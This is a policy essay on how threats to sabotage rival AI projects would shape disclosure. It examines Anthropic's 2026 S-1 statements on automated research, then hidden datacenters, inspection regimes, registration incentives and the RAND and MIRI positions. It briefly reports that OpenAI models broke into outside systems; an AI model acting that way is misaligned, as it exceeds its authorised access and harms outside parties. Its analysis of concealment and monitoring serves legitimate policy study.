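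Anthropic went through this process in 2026, announcing on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC (Anthropic, 2026). It published the full version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. According to Anthropic's October notice (2026), the company cannot sell any shares until the registration takes effect.

Foreign governments could learn a great deal from Anthropic's filings, including how much computing it has promised to buy over the next two decades, which no satellite could show. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports the disclosure that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes about 90 percent of its own code. Anthropic also warned that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk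 factors include human extinction* (2026). The first amendment to the filing put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate Anthropic earned in the third quarter. Of the total, $121.3 billion is for Google's cloud, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

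The most sensitive disclosure concerned automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety rules it sets for itself, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The company reaches this threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it sees or expects progress at twice the normal pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and the trend likely to accelerate further.

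Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions of Anthropic's paragraph about significant acceleration. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice such an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

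This is less than an intelligence recursion, since Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to replacing its researchers. But it is near enough to one that a worried government watching for a recursion would want to know about it. Anthropic published its own assessment of its research in a document that anyone can download.

Foreign readers noticed within a day of the first amendment. An article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026; "Anthropic warns that AI's recursive self-improvement is close at hand"), translated the key passage and relayed Anthropic's statement that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight. The article also noted that sceptics regard a prospectus as partly promotional, which a Chinese intelligence analyst would have to take into account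 as well.

Securities disclosure rules cover facts that matter to investors. They don't specifically require a company to say whether it wants superintelligence, but a company whose strategy depends on automating research can hardly explain its spending without mentioning that automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's claim that without it, Anthropic will lose to rivals. A California law signed in September 2025 also required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though they could redact trade secrets and information that would endanger national security.

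### Ways around disclosure

A company can avoid a prospectus by staying private. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Altman did not give secrecy as a reason. But if a company can raise $30 billion in private meetings, a public declaration is worth much less to it than the total capital it needs.

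Customers do not need to hear much about a company's ambitions either. According to Rijo, Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each bring in at least $100,000 a year. They need to know what Claude can do now, not what Anthropic hopes to build in 2030. Recruiting is harder to do without stating ambitions publicly. A researcher choosing between several rich companies may care a lot about their ultimate goals, and a company that told thousands of candidates its goals in confidence could not expect all of them to keep the secret.

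A state project can escape nearly all of this because it sells no shares and a legislature can fund it through a classified budget. Even a listed company could stay partly silent by working for such a project, since SEC rules forbid companies to include classified information in a registration statement. If Washington decided to hide a bid for superintelligence, classification would be the obvious method, and company prospectuses would omit the classified details.

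### Who would fall silent first?

Those who decide whether to declare an AI goal are not always the ones who would suffer an attack in response. An American company benefits from talking about superintelligence, but if a foreign government responded with sabotage, the resulting power cuts and lost services would hurt many people outside the company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that talking about superintelligence adds $100 billion to a company's value. That is 5 percent of the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was reportedly aiming for. An attack would do $1 trillion of harm, of which the company would bear $400 billion. A centralized state that funds its program in private would bear the full $1 trillion of harm but gain only $20 billion from a public declaration.

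| Who decides | Benefit of declaring | Harm the decider counts | Silence is better if declaring adds more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | $100 billion | $400 billion | 25 percentage points |
| American government | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10 percentage points |
| Centralized state | $20 billion | $1 trillion | 2 percentage points |

If declaring AI ambitions added 5 percentage points to the chance of an attack, the centralized state would stop declaring them, but the American government and the American company would both continue. At 15 points, the American government would want the company to stop, but the company would still gain by continuing. The government would then have to persuade it, pay it or find a legal way to silence it.

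The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to legally force companies to stay silent about their AI ambitions. The government's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude isn't about declarations, but it shows some of the obstacles. Nolan reports that the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. In August 2026, a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A Chinese company that defied an instruction to stop mentioning superintelligence would have no comparable court to turn to.

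A threat triggered by declarations would therefore fall hardest on the countries that already reveal the most. If China made the threat, it would find triggers every week in American strategy papers, speeches and securities filings, many of them meaningless. If the United States made it, Chinese officials could keep publishing plans about AI in factories and hospitals without triggering it. American analysts would have to decide whether a speech by Alibaba's chief executive counted as a declaration by China, and Beijing could settle the question by telling executives to stop giving such speeches. The United States would then lose one of its few early clues about Chinese ambitions. It would gain little in return, because a state that had already stopped talking about superintelligence would have no declarations left to withdraw.

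Open and closed countries differ less in their ability to conceal AI ambitions than their political systems suggest. China has to tell thousands of officials what it wants, which is how Reuters traced the Qiming recruitment program through local government websites. Chinese AI companies, like American ones, also compete for investors. The United States has built weapons in secret before, so an open political system does not rule out a secret program.

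### Would American silence conceal much?

Information also leaks from open countries, so America's AI ambitions might be easy to discover even if it stayed silent. In late September 2026, Reuters reported on Anthropic's prospectus four weeks before the prospectus was published. The next day, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Basu describes both stories in an account of one day's AI news.

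Leaks make silence less attractive as well as less effective. If declaring would add 12 percentage points to the risk of attack, the American government in the example would prefer silence, because it would accept at most 10 points of added risk for the benefit of declaring. But if leaks would reveal its aim half the time anyway, silence would reduce the risk by only 6 points, which isn't enough to justify giving up that benefit. A centralized state whose aims leaked one time in ten would still reduce its risk by almost 11 points, far above its limit of 2. So the reply about leaks implies that rivals would lose less if the United States went silent, but it also strengthens the conclusion that China would go silent first.

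Leaks are a more reliable source of information about some projects than others. Anthropic's prospectus passed through lawyers, auditors and 22 underwriting banks, and the company planned to publish it anyway. Fewer people would see a classified laboratory's documents, and they would face harsher penalties for disclosing them. The OpenAI warnings reached the public only after the harm had happened, which is too late for a government that wants to prevent harm.

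Secrets can also leak to the wrong people. Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, while Harry Truman, as vice president, knew almost nothing about it. A secret American AI project might likewise hide little from Beijing but a great deal from Congress and the public. That would reassure a rival considering sabotage, provided its spies were good. But silence would deprive the Americans who would live with the consequences of a warning, because they have no spies to tell them about the project.

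### Signs of more guarded language

Some AI companies already word their statements carefully, but it is unclear whether they do so because of foreign threats or for the reasons companies usually have.

Anthropic's prospectus is one possible example of concealment. The company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thinks it mentioned this only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. If he is right, this was public relations aimed at shareholders. A company trying to calm Beijing would more likely have played down its automated research, but Anthropic described that research in more detail with each amendment.

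Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a better example of vagueness. The public version said that the company's research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. METR thought that the published text understated the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models, which were the evidence behind November's decision that the company had met its threshold.

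Zinner quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is commercial secrecy, which would make sense even if every rival were American. Since the other developers include Chinese laboratories, Anthropic may also have had foreign rivals in mind. But a company that fears rivals will copy its methods should hide those methods, and can still boast about its goals. If it fears that declaring its goals will lead a rival to sabotage its datacenters, it should hide the goals and can still publish its methods.

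Regulation can also explain some silences. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law restricts how a company may promote its shares during a public offering. Anthropic's June notice cites Rule 135, which allows only a bare announcement of a planned sale. Lawyers may have preferred to keep a dramatic claim about self-improving AI inside the filing, next to the warnings. Anthropic had also promised further reports and may have been waiting to finish them.

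Even an obvious gap in a document can have an innocent explanation. When the October filing appeared without third-quarter results, some people accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too little time to prepare them to the required standard. He predicted that the results would appear in the next amendment, and they did a week later.

Other evidence suggests that governments and AI companies will talk more openly. In June 2026, 15 months after MAIM was published, Anthropic warned publicly that AI might soon begin to improve itself recursively and asked laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). More than three months after that warning, the American government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its official term, which it would probably not have done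 if it expected the word to attract saboteurs.

These examples don't support the claim that foreign threats have made AI developers more guarded, but they don't refute it either, because no government has yet announced that it would sabotage a rival for declaring an AI goal. An instruction to officials or employees to avoid the word "superintelligence" would be as good evidence as the gag order on Made in China 2025 if it came soon after a foreign threat and was explicitly a response to it.

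## Which triggers would encourage openness instead?

A government that wants its rival to keep publishing AI plans can threaten to act on other triggers, such as the rival concentrating large amounts of computing power, fully automating AI research, leaving facilities out of an inventory it has agreed to file, or refusing to admit inspectors. The rival could still escape each of these threats by hiding something, so the choice of trigger should depend partly on what is hardest to hide.

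### What a state would hide

| Trigger | What a state would hide to escape it | How costly hiding is | Harmless activity it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared goals | Its aims | Little beyond the lost publicity | Boasts and official slogans |
| Large concentrations of computing power | Datacenters, or the links between smaller ones | Very high for one large site, lower for many small ones | Cloud services, chatbots and scientific computing |
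| Fully automated AI research | How its laboratories use AI | Low, since the work needs no special building | AI-assisted programming and safety research |
| Undeclared facilities | Whole sites and the records of their supplies | High for large sites, low for small ones | Paperwork errors and unrelated military computing |
| Refusal of inspection | Evidence inside a site before inspectors arrive | Low for software, high for machinery | Protecting trade secrets or possible bombing targets |

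In the MIRI critique of MAIM, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. A declared goal is easy to monitor, but a state can build superintelligence without declaring it. Automated research is closer to the danger but much harder to monitor. Computing power is fairly easy to monitor and define, and a state can't build superintelligence without crossing a limit on it as long as superintelligence takes a great deal of computing.

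A large datacenter is the hardest item in the table to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a state might covertly power one with a military reactor. The reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that inspectors would struggle to find underwater datacenters. Either project would be enormous, and the suppliers of the many specialised parts would know about the sale.

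But a threat against all large datacenters would cover many that are used for ordinary business. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 datacenters above 10 megawatts worldwide, and there are probably many more now. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states face when they want to curb military competition over a technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. A fixed size limit would also become less useful over time. The computing that chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so in five years a 1-megawatt site could do the work of a 10-megawatt site today.

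Automated AI research is easier to hide because a company can run it on the same chips that serve its customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A company could make counting even harder by publishing less about how it works. Anthropic has told investors how much of its research its own AI performs, and a threat against automated research would give it a strong reason to stop sharing this. This trigger could therefore suppress some of the same disclosures as a threat against declared goals.

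A state threatened over its datacenters or research can only give them up or hide them. If the threat covers only undeclared facilities, the state can also avoid it by registering them in an inventory. Innocent owners could still break the rule by mistake. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so a university department that forgot to register them would have an undeclared facility.

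A state can't hide from inspectors that it has refused an inspection. It would be more likely to remove the evidence and then let them in. The draft would give it 24 hours to open a suspected site, during which others could watch the site and search anyone leaving. The state couldn't empty a large datacenter in that time, but it could easily delete files. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because they can find traces of uranium on surfaces long after a state has cleaned up.

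### Protecting what a state registers

Rivals could reverse the trigger by promising not to attack registered AI projects and threatening only unregistered ones. A state would then become safer by revealing more. India and Pakistan made a similar promise in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. However, their agreement contains no threat against unlisted sites, and neither country can be sure that the other's list is complete.

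Economists have studied a similar choice in law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider people who have done something harmful. They can report it and pay a certain penalty, r, or say nothing and risk a larger penalty, s, with probability p. They report it only if

r ≤ p × s

Companies report toxic spills and drivers report accidents partly because the law usually treats people more harshly if they fail to. The authorities also save effort because they do not have to search for people who have come forward.

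A state that registers an AI project exposes some of its secrets to inspectors. Suppose this exposure does the state 12 units of harm, while a rival's response to discovering an unregistered project would do 100. The state is better off registering only if the chance of discovery is above 12 percent.

That chance grows with the number of hidden sites. Suppose, as before, that a rival has a 5 percent chance of finding each site in a year, and that finding one exposes the whole project. Inspections still cost 12 in total.

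| Hidden sites | Chance that the rival finds at least one | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5 | Hide |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | Hide |
| 3 | 14% | 14 | Register |
| 10 | 40% | 40 | Register |

Concealment also takes money and effort. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, points out that people who report themselves do not have to spend resources on avoiding detection. If hiding the AI project cost 5 units, registering would be the better choice once the chance of discovery rose above 7 percent. Distrust raises this threshold. If the state thought there was a 10 percent chance that its rival would attack the registered project anyway, registering would cost 22 units. Leaving aside the cost of hiding, the chance of discovery would then have to exceed 22 percent for registering to be the better choice.

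In practice, many people do not report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the penalty reduction may be too small, that some people underestimate the risk of punishment, and that others know they are unlikely to be caught. For AI, the last group is the most worrying. A state with a small, efficient project may know that satellites cannot find it. The reverse rule would work best on the large datacenters that rivals would probably have found anyway.

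Rivals would also have to keep searching after a state had registered its projects. Kaplow and Shavell note that a confession ends the search when police are investigating a single crime, but not when many people may have broken a rule, because one person's admission does not clear the others. Similarly, a state could register ten datacenters and hide an eleventh. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest rewarding whistleblowers who reveal hidden datacenters, which would raise the chance of discovery even for sites that satellites miss.

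### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear safeguards partly follow the reverse rule. A country that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons can run reactors and enrich uranium for peaceful purposes if it declares the material and lets the IAEA inspect it. A country that does the same work in secret breaks its agreement, even if the work is peaceful. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities.

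The IAEA had to strengthen this system after 1991, when its inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden close to the buildings they were visiting. In 1997 its board approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material as well as check what a state has declared. By June 2025 the protocol applied in 144 states.

Inspections have not always protected a site from attack. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor although it was open to inspectors, and started bombing Iran the morning after Iran told the IAEA about its Isfahan plant. Israel had prepared the campaign long before, so the disclosure did not cause it. But a government deciding whether to register a datacenter would still have reason to doubt that doing so would protect the site.

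The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their weapons facilities and then destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. Scher and colleagues report that members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. A state that complies gives up its weapons but avoids the sanctions it could face if caught hiding them.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. Inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, however, and international investigators held it responsible for another sarin attack in 2017. The threat had exposed most of the arsenal, but Syria could still keep or rebuild a dangerous part of it.

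Any member of the convention can demand an inspection at short notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft AI agreement is weaker. Its council would initially consist of the United States and China and would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its satellites and spies. An agreement between two superpowers may not be able to do better, but refusal of inspection would be a poor trigger if the accused country could block the order to inspect.

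### Could protection license a race?

If registering a project protected it from attack, a state could race towards superintelligence in full view of its rivals. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, reporting leaves deterrence unchanged only if the penalty for reporting, r, equals the expected penalty for hiding, which is the probability of being caught, p, times the penalty if caught, s. If r is lower, people still report their offences, but more people commit them.

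Suppose a rival has a 40 percent chance of discovering a hidden AI project, and discovery again means a loss of 100. A state that values the project at 30 will not start it, because the expected loss is 40. If the state can register the project and lose only 12, it will start the project and gain 18. The reverse rule then produces openness by encouraging a project that the threat would have prevented.

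Limits on registered projects can solve this problem. If the state also had to accept limits on training and lost 27 as a result, its total loss from registering would be 39. It would lose slightly more by hiding, but both losses exceed the project's value of 30, so the state would not pursue it openly or in secret.

Scher and colleagues tie protection to limits in this way, since owners who registered their chips would still be bound by the ban on large training runs. The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated goals. A state would gain nothing by staying silent about its goals, because inspectors would not have to establish them.

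Strict limits only work if rivals are good at finding hidden projects. If the chance of discovery in the example fell from 40 to 30 percent, a state that wanted the project badly enough would rather hide it than lose 39 by registering it. For the state to register, the limits could then impose a loss of no more than 18. Rivals could try to make up for poor detection by threatening a harsher response, but that would make every mistake more dangerous.

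### The dispute over red lines

Abecassis wants rivals to draw red lines early, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters, because these are easier to monitor. A line at fully automated research would come as late as possible and leave almost no margin for error. It would also be vulnerable to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

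The slicing could go a long way before research is fully automated. Suppose people still do 1 percent of an AI laboratory's work, in tasks that have to follow one after another, and AI does the rest almost instantly. The laboratory could then work up to 100 times as fast as it did without AI. Real research has other bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments, so the actual gain would be smaller. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures raise the same difficulty, because the company decided it had met its own threshold for accelerated research while its people were still directing the work.

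Abecassis thinks moving the trigger earlier, to AI models that can automate research, would not help much. Models tend to improve at many tasks at once, so a company trying to build a better programming assistant may also produce a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign government would know even less about the model's capabilities than its developers do.

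Early lines have a drawback too, as Abecassis acknowledges, because they would delay some of AI's benefits. Threatening chip factories would also be an odd way to deter China or the United States, since most AI chips come from Taiwan.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the recursion line and think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival crossed it with a huge fleet of AI systems. They accept that this line might be too late, but expect their proposed inspections to help states enforce earlier lines.

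Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to clarify their red lines through continuing talks.

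But they reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term means too little for a rival to know what to avoid. This would rule out the most obvious threat tied to a declaration, since AGI is one of the goals AI companies declare most often. "Superintelligence" would be hard to defend as a better trigger now that American agencies use "Super Intelligence" for any kind of AI.

An unclear red line would be riskier for AI than it is for cyberattacks. A country loses little by not attacking power grids, so it can stay well away from the American line on cyberattacks. To stay well away from an unclear line on AI research, it would have to give up work that it considers vital to its economy.

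Ambiguity is also a bad fit for the reverse rule, because a government cannot register a facility if it does not know which facilities count. The threat behind the rule can be vague about how a state will respond, as long as the duty to register is clear about what it covers. Hendrycks and Khoja mention tax law as an unusually precise and fragile area of law. Tax law also depends heavily on people reporting their own affairs, which would be very hard to do if the only requirement were to pay a reasonable amount.

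Abecassis has the better trigger for encouraging openness, because a large datacenter is hard to hide and a company can register one without revealing how it does its research. But Hendrycks and Khoja better explain what rivals fear. A government that never mentioned automated research would still be alarmed to discover it inside a registered datacenter, so a register would need rules about how owners use their chips as well as where they keep them.

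### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, so that neither has to choose a trigger. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier argued that MAIM's threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also saw no obvious threshold for an attack, and warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because each side would have to watch the other so nervously.

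Mazarr calls the alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Besides promising restraint, the United States would gather as much intelligence as it could about foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and infrastructure more resilient. Resilience is the most important element. Mazarr compares it to the superpowers' ability during the Cold War to retaliate after a first strike, which gave each less reason to fear one.

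Much of this plan would encourage openness. A state that expects no attack has little reason to hide its goals, and one that can recover quickly from an attack has less reason to hide its datacenters. But Mazarr's version of resilience includes "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of the AI infrastructure. If both countries followed that advice while trying to learn everything about each other's programs, each would undermine the other's intelligence gathering. Under the reverse rule, the hidden parts would be undeclared facilities.

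Mazarr would protect AI chips from attack, which makes a promise of restraint less important. Scher and colleagues instead want states to bring their chips together in a limited number of registered sites, partly because rivals could disable those sites more easily if a state broke the agreement. This would deliberately leave the chips exposed, so states would have to rely heavily on a promise of restraint.

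Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that making AI projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage would leave a MAIM-style threat entirely dependent on missiles, which would make it dangerously unstable. Mazarr could answer that rivals should not make such threats. This answer works only if both sides keep their promises in a crisis, and Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

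A government could keep most of Mazarr's resilience without the secrecy. It could build spare datacenters, stock replacement equipment, back up its models, and register all the sites. Attackers would know where everything was but would have less to gain from hitting any one site. This would be more expensive than hiding a few sites, and it would not protect against an attacker able to strike every site at once.

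### Questions instead of threats

A government could also respond to a rival's declaration that it wants superintelligence by asking what the rival means and monitoring its program more closely, but never by threatening or using force.

The draft agreement has a procedure that would suit such questions. A state worried about another's activities sends a notice, which the other must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days (the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten). If the answer is unsatisfactory, the worried state can take the matter to the council and ask for an inspection. Two governments could agree to exchange questions on a similar timetable without adopting the limits on AI.

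Closer monitoring would still give states some reason to stay silent. In the earlier example, the benefits of declaring ranged evenly from 0 to 20 units, and a state would lose 100 units if attacked. Suppose a declaration no longer provokes an attack, but the extra monitoring raises from 5 to 8 percent the chance that the rival finds some other reason to attack. Declaring then carries an expected loss of 3 units, and 85 percent of the ambitious states still do it, compared with none when declaring raised the chance of an attack to 25 percent.

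The promise would be harder to keep than it seems. In the previous example of a hundred AI programs, analysts who saw a worrying investigation would put the chance of a bid for dominance at 80 percent if the program had declared that aim, but at 50 percent if they ignored declarations. Suppose the government would use force once the chance reached 60 percent. To keep its promise, it would have to act on the 50 percent figure and hold back, although it believed the real chance was 80 percent. It could look for more evidence, and a second, independent investigation with a worrying result would raise the 50 percent to 90. The policy would therefore delay action more often than prevent it. But a government that believed it was running out of time would be tempted to break its promise.

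A rival would be aware of that temptation. It could not inspect the reasoning of another country's leaders, and those leaders might soon be out of office. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) shows how hard it is to verify promises even when there is something to inspect. It considers how the United States could guarantee that it would not use powerful AI to overpower its adversaries, for example by making AI systems refuse to help. Nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable, and anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can easily remove the refusals.

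Written rules can also allow stated intentions to serve as a trigger. The draft agreement allows force as a last resort against a state that "imminently intends" to start forbidden work, and a minister's speech could easily become part of the evidence of that intent. The parties could make the promise clearer by ruling out public statements as evidence of intent and requiring proof of an activity or a facility. The draft already requires a state that uses force to identify publicly the activities and equipment it is targeting. If the state named only a speech, or equipment that turned out not to exist, everyone would see that it had broken the rule, though only after the attack.

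The best evidence for the promise would be a long record of keeping it. Rivals have had many chances to react to American declarations, including President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, but no government has publicly threatened to attack American datacenters because of them. Beijing and Washington could therefore present the promise as what they already do, which is easier to believe than a change of policy. The record is less reassuring about a future crisis, because neither government has yet faced such a declaration while believing that its rival was about to succeed.

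A state does not have to believe the promise completely to stay open about its aims. Suppose it would lose 3 units by declaring them if the promise holds and 20 if the promise is empty, and it sees a one in four chance that the promise is empty. Its expected loss from declaring is then about 7 units, and almost two-thirds of the ambitious states in the example would still declare their aims.
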